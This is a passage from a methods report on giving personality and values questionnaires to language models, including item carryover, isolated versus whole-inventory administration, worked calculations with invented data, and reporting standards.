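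Giving the items one at a time might help, because models given the whole questionnaire in a single call often failed to separate subscales that people distinguish. The researchers compared the correlations between items from different subscales with those between items from the same subscale. By a common standard, 67 per cent of subscale pairs were too similar for the average model, compared with 33 per cent for the employees.

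These correlations have two possible causes. A model may choose a rating early in the call and reuse it for similar items. This carryover should weaken when the items are in separate calls. Or the model may reduce the persona to a general impression, such as "hardworking", and answer every item from that impression. Separate calls wouldn't prevent this, because every call repeats the persona. The researchers calculated the correlations only for the single-call form, so they can't tell the two causes apart.

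### Do isolated scores match a model's behaviour?

In all three studies, the prompt described a person for the model to imitate. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a questionnaire describes the model itself. It compares questionnaire scores with the responses the model was likely to give to ordinary users, for eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families.

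The researchers gave the questionnaires in isolated form, with one item per prompt and no persona. Each model answered every item twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, and they averaged the two ratings. The questionnaires were a 44-item and a 10-item version of the Big Five Inventory and two questionnaires about personal values.

For the behavioural measure, Song and colleagues used 104 real questions and requests for advice, each with five possible responses. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the responses were to their own thinking and completed short personality and values questionnaires. A response counted as agreeable, for example, if people who scored higher on agreeableness tended to identify with it more. The team calculated how likely each model was to write each response and averaged the results by trait.

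They then ranked the five traits from strongest to weakest in each profile and correlated the rankings. The two Big Five questionnaires agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.77. The response profile agreed much less with either one, averaging 0.26 with the longer questionnaire and 0.11 with the shorter. The results for values were similar.

The average of 0.26 is imprecise because the correlations for the eight models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. If we treat the models as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.7. There is stronger evidence that the questionnaires agreed better with each other than with the response profile, since the difference was statistically significant for both personality and values.

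People whose data the researchers hadn't used to classify the responses tended to prefer the responses that matched their own questionnaire scores, which suggests that the responses do relate to personality. The method is still limited because it measures the probability of a few prepared responses, not what a model writes freely. Longer responses also tend to be less probable because they contain more words, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length.

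The isolated items still formed coherent traits. On the 44-item questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained on average 49 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with about 9 per cent expected by chance. Carryover can't have caused this, because the items were isolated. In the response profile, the trait explained no more of the variation than expected by chance.

Song and colleagues think the wording of questionnaire items makes it obvious what the items measure. To test this, they rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and on average the questionnaires agreed better with the response profile.

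Even when an item about forgiveness is presented alone, a model may recognise from the wording what the item measures and give a flattering answer.

The researchers also tested whether good imitation on a questionnaire carries over to behaviour. They told seven of the models to answer as members of particular groups, such as people over 80 or people with left-wing views, and compared the changes in the models' values with real group differences from a large European survey. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average was 0.60 on the longer values questionnaire but −0.03 for the responses to everyday questions. So a form that helps a model fill in a questionnaire like a particular kind of person may not help it respond to everyday questions like that kind of person.

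None of these four studies tests which form better predicts a model's behaviour. A researcher could test this with the materials from Song and colleagues by giving the same eight models all 44 items in one prompt and checking whether the resulting profiles match the response profiles better or worse than the isolated ones did. If the whole questionnaire made the models describe themselves more favourably, as it did in the batch-size experiment, and their responses to users were less admirable than those descriptions, the isolated scores should match better. But if models mostly give noncommittal answers to single items, the whole-inventory scores could match better. With only eight models and five traits, only a large difference would show up clearly.

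## Which form should a researcher use, and how can carryover be measured?

Nobody has yet shown which form best predicts how a model behaves, so researchers have to choose on other grounds. Giving the whole inventory at once is cheaper, but the main disagreement is about what context a model should have when it rates an item.

### The dispute over isolated items

Serapio-García and colleagues gave each item separately so that the content of other items could not influence the answer and item order could not add measurement error. This also lets a researcher drop an item that turns out to be badly worded and keep the other ratings. In a sequential run, dropping the item's rating doesn't remove any effect it had on later answers, because the model gave them with the faulty item in its context.

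Sandhan and colleagues object that isolated items can't reveal how a conversation changes a model. A long exchange with a student, for example, might shift a tutoring chatbot away from the personality its developers intended. They therefore recommend that anyone assessing a model's personality include conversation history.

A half-finished questionnaire isn't a realistic conversation history either, since students don't ask their tutor to rate 60 statements. Sandhan and colleagues accept that questionnaires may not represent real conversations and describe their work as a controlled first step. Their argument supports testing a model partway through a tutoring session more than it supports sequential administration.

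Researchers can add realistic context without adding other items. *PTCBENCH* (2026) describes a test in which a model rates personality items before and after reading a scenario, such as being in a busy social venue or having recently lost a job. The model receives the items individually, but the test also keeps a conversation history that gives older exchanges less weight. To isolate each item fully, a researcher could present it in a fresh call, preceded by the same scenario or tutoring transcript. Any change in the ratings would then come from the added context, because the model would see no other items.

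### The dispute over the whole inventory

A researcher might give the model the whole inventory because psychologists collected the human norms from people who filled in whole questionnaires. However, carryover and test recognition can then affect the score.

Giving the whole questionnaire at once can affect a model's answers much more than a person's. Earlier items barely move people's average self-ratings, while GPT-4's scores moved by more than a human standard deviation when it received 20 items together. This difference weakens an otherwise good argument for using the whole questionnaire, which is that people also recognise personality tests and some try to look good, so the human norms already include this effect and removing it from the model's scores alone would be unfair.

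The savings matter mainly when thousands of simulated respondents each need a long description. *SCBO* (2026), which proposes a method for grouping survey questions into batches, points out that questions in one batch can also share a larger pool of the respondent's known answers within the same limit on prompt length. But the researcher then has to choose and order the questions in each batch carefully.

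### Matching the form to the purpose

A researcher who wants a model's default answer to a single question should present items one at a time, with an instruction that doesn't mention a personality test. They should also report how often the model refused or chose the midpoint, because a score near 3 may mean only that the model avoided describing itself.

No form reproduces the conditions under which people answered the questionnaire. A cautious researcher comparing a model with human norms would give it the items both one at a time and as a whole questionnaire, and claim a difference from people only if it appears both ways. This rule would exclude a claim about conscientiousness in GPT-4 from 2023, which scored below the human average with single items and above it in batches of 20.

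For simulated survey respondents, the choice depends on what the survey is for. Estimating what percentage of people trust the courts requires an accurate distribution for one question, while finding out whether people who distrust the courts also distrust the police requires realistic combinations of answers from each respondent. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reports that, among models trained on survey data, those that learned to answer complete questionnaires in a fixed order captured the relationships between answers better than those trained on single questions, but usually matched each question's distribution less well. The paper's own method uses one model to estimate the distribution for each question and another to generate complete questionnaires.

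That trade-off may not apply to models without such training. In the experiment by Kreutner and colleagues, nine of ten ordinary models matched the human distributions better when questions were asked in sequence than in isolation. The difference may arise because training on single questions teaches a model their distributions directly, which leaves less for shared context to improve. A pilot study with real respondents' answers is a safer guide than either result.

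Isolated items are better for monitoring one model repeatedly, because a change in one answer can't spread to the others. If an update makes the model rate itself slightly less talkative, that rating could change many later ones in a sequential run and make a narrow change look like a broad change in personality.

Questioning a model during a conversation may also change what the researcher wants to measure. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines this with probes, which estimate a state from the numbers inside a model. It reports that asking for a numeric rating moved the measured state by a similar amount whatever the question was about, and on average in the same direction. A researcher can avoid disturbing the conversation by asking the question in a copy of the transcript and continuing the original without it.

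### Measuring carryover

To measure carryover, a researcher can give a model every item alone and then give it the same items in context, in several random orders. Both conditions need repeated runs, with the same instruction, rating scale and order of answer options throughout. The option order matters because, in earlier work that Kreutner and colleagues summarise, all nine models tested chose an answer more often when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often in that position.

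Three estimates describe the carryover:

- The context shift of an item is its mean rating in context minus its mean rating alone.
- The slope over position is the average change in a rating, relative to the same item's mean rating alone, for each step later in the questionnaire.
- The effect of the preceding answer is how much a rating changes when the answer just before it is one point higher.

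Here is an invented data set in which a model answered four extraversion items in sequence, once in one order and once in the reverse order. The ratings of the last two items are already reverse-scored.

| Item | Mean alone | First order | Second order | Context shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party | 3 | 3 (position 1) | 4 (position 4) | 0.5 |
| I start conversations | 4 | 4 (position 2) | 5 (position 3) | 0.5 |
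| I don't talk a lot | 3 | 4 (position 3) | 4 (position 2) | 1.0 |
| I keep in the background | 2 | 4 (position 4) | 2 (position 1) | 1.0 |

The context shift of "I am the life of the party" is (3 + 4) / 2 − 3 = 0.5. The average shift over the four items is 0.75, which raises the trait score from 3.0 to 3.75. Both orders give a trait score of 3.75, so a researcher who compared only the trait scores would find no order effect, even though "I keep in the background" changed by two points.

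To calculate the slope, a researcher first subtracts each item's mean rating when given alone from its rating in context. The differences are 0, 0, 1 and 2 in the first order and 0, 1, 1 and 1 in the second. They average 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 at positions 1 to 4, so the slope is 0.5 points per position. The subtraction is necessary because some items get higher ratings than others regardless of position.

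The average difference at position 1 should be close to 0 in a sequential run. In a whole-inventory run, a clear difference at that position must come from the other items, because the model has not given any answers yet.

The same differences can be used to estimate the effect of the preceding answer. Six ratings have another rating before them. When the preceding difference was 0, the next differences were 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. When it was 1, they were 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.33. The estimated effect is the difference between the unrounded averages, which is 0.67 points.

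This apparently strong consistency pressure comes entirely from position. Ratings rise through the questionnaire, so a high rating tends to follow another high one even if neither influences the other. Position 3 is the only place where the preceding differences were unequal (0 in one order and 1 in the other), and in both orders the rating there was 1 point above the item's mean when given alone. The estimated effect of the preceding answer is therefore zero when position is held constant. A real study has enough data to include position and the preceding answer in one regression.

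Even then, a run in which the model happens to describe someone outgoing will have high ratings throughout. Planting the preceding answer avoids this problem. The researcher inserts a 5 in some runs and a 1 in others, keeps everything else the same, and calculates

effect = (mean next rating after a 5 − mean next rating after a 1) / 4.

Leaving the ratings unflipped here helps to tell repetition from inference, because only inference makes the effect negative for two items with opposite keying.

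Armstrong planted answers in this way for yes/no questions. He also used two versions of the instruction, one listing Yes first and the other No, and averaged the results so that a preference for one position wouldn't be mistaken for carryover. Since planted answers may not affect later answers the way a model's own do, it makes sense to report estimates from both.

### How many orders and runs?

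Repeating one item order many times provides little evidence about other orders. *Position* (2025) reports 100 runs of the Big Five Inventory-2 with GPT-4, at a temperature of 1, with the items in their original order and earlier answers in the context. Eighteen of the 60 items received the same rating in every run, but the runs can't show whether another order would have changed those ratings.

If ratings have a standard deviation of σₒ between orders and σᵣ between runs of the same order, the standard error of an item's mean in context is

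√(σₒ² / O + σᵣ² / (O × R)),

where O is the number of orders and R is the number of runs of each. With invented values of 0.4 for σₒ and 0.3 for σᵣ, 30 runs give these standard errors:

| Orders | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.40 |

Using thirty item orders once each gives the most precise mean, but without repeating an order, the researcher can't separate order effects from chance. Using fifteen orders twice each allows the researcher to do so with little loss of precision. Kim and Cho needed their repeated fixed-order passes for the same reason.

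*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a fuller version of this calculation, which divides the variance of a model's scores among items, prompt variants, repeated runs and the interactions between them. Researchers could add item order as another source of variance. The prompt variants must all measure the same thing and use the same answer format and level of reasoning.

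Some studies deliberately use one fixed order. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes giving items in their original order so that every model gets the same sequence. But order affects some models more than others, so the same sequence may shift one model's scores but not another's. A fixed order also makes the slope over position hard to interpret, because each position always contains the same item after the same earlier items.

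Thirty runs of each form would take about 2.7 million input tokens, based on the token counts in the 60-item example at the beginning of the report. The sequential runs would use almost 90 per cent of them. A researcher with a small budget could measure carryover on a sample of the items.

With open-weight models, researchers can also suppress carryover by removing the shared yes/no component that Armstrong identified. When he left the first token of the text unchanged, the removal did little harm to most models' general language ability. But it can change the isolated answers that a researcher wanted to protect. After the removal, two Qwen3 models changed their answers to more than a third of the questions when asked them alone.

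### What a report should state

The closest thing to an agreed standard is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science studies that use language models. A panel of experts voted on its contents in two rounds, with 68 in the first and 80 in the second (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*). The 14 items that received more than two-thirds of the final votes form a minimum standard for reporting.

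Several of the 14 entries in the *GUIDE-LLM* template apply directly to questionnaires, but none is specifically for batch size or item order. The entry on context mode distinguishes an ongoing chat from separate calls. Isolated and whole-inventory administration both use separate calls, so a researcher could fill in this entry correctly without telling readers which one was used. The complete prompts would show this, but a prompt template with a placeholder marked "items" would not.

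The table lists what readers need, with invented examples from a sequential study:

| What to state | Example | GUIDE-LLM entry |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Sequential, with a new conversation for each run | Context mode, in part |
| Batch size | One item per message | None |
| Item order | 15 random orders, published with the data | None |
| Visible answers | All earlier items and replies stay in the context; saved memory is off | Context mode and persistent memory, in part |
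| Invalid answers | One retry, then missing; 1.2 per cent missing | Post-processing |
| Runs per condition | Two per order, and 30 of each item alone | Model configuration |

Researchers need to explain invalid answers more fully in a sequential study than in an isolated one. If a model refuses an item, the refusal stays in its context and may make further refusals more likely. A researcher who asks again has to say whether the failed attempt remained in the conversation. When a model answers the whole inventory at once and skips an item, every later rating can be matched to the wrong statement, unless the model also writes each item's number or label.

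The wording of the prompt affects how many answers are unusable. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that checks replies for refusals and marks ambiguous ones as inconclusive. In tests of three prompts, the toolkit's rule-based check failed to match 1.99 per cent of replies to an answer option when the instruction resembled one written for people, and 1.17 per cent when the prompt specified a structured format. Shares this small rarely matter, but if a model refuses many isolated items and few in a batch, leaving out the refusals means comparing different sets of answers. Researchers should therefore report the share of unusable answers for each form.

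The choice of variation measure also matters. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) clearly describes its form, with batches of ten items in random order and 100 iterations per model, but it measures steadiness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. On a five-point scale, a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a coefficient of 7.5 per cent for a trait score of 4 and 15 per cent for a score of 2. A model that scores 2 for neuroticism would therefore look twice as steady if the researcher reversed the scale and called the trait emotional stability, even though the standard deviation would not change.
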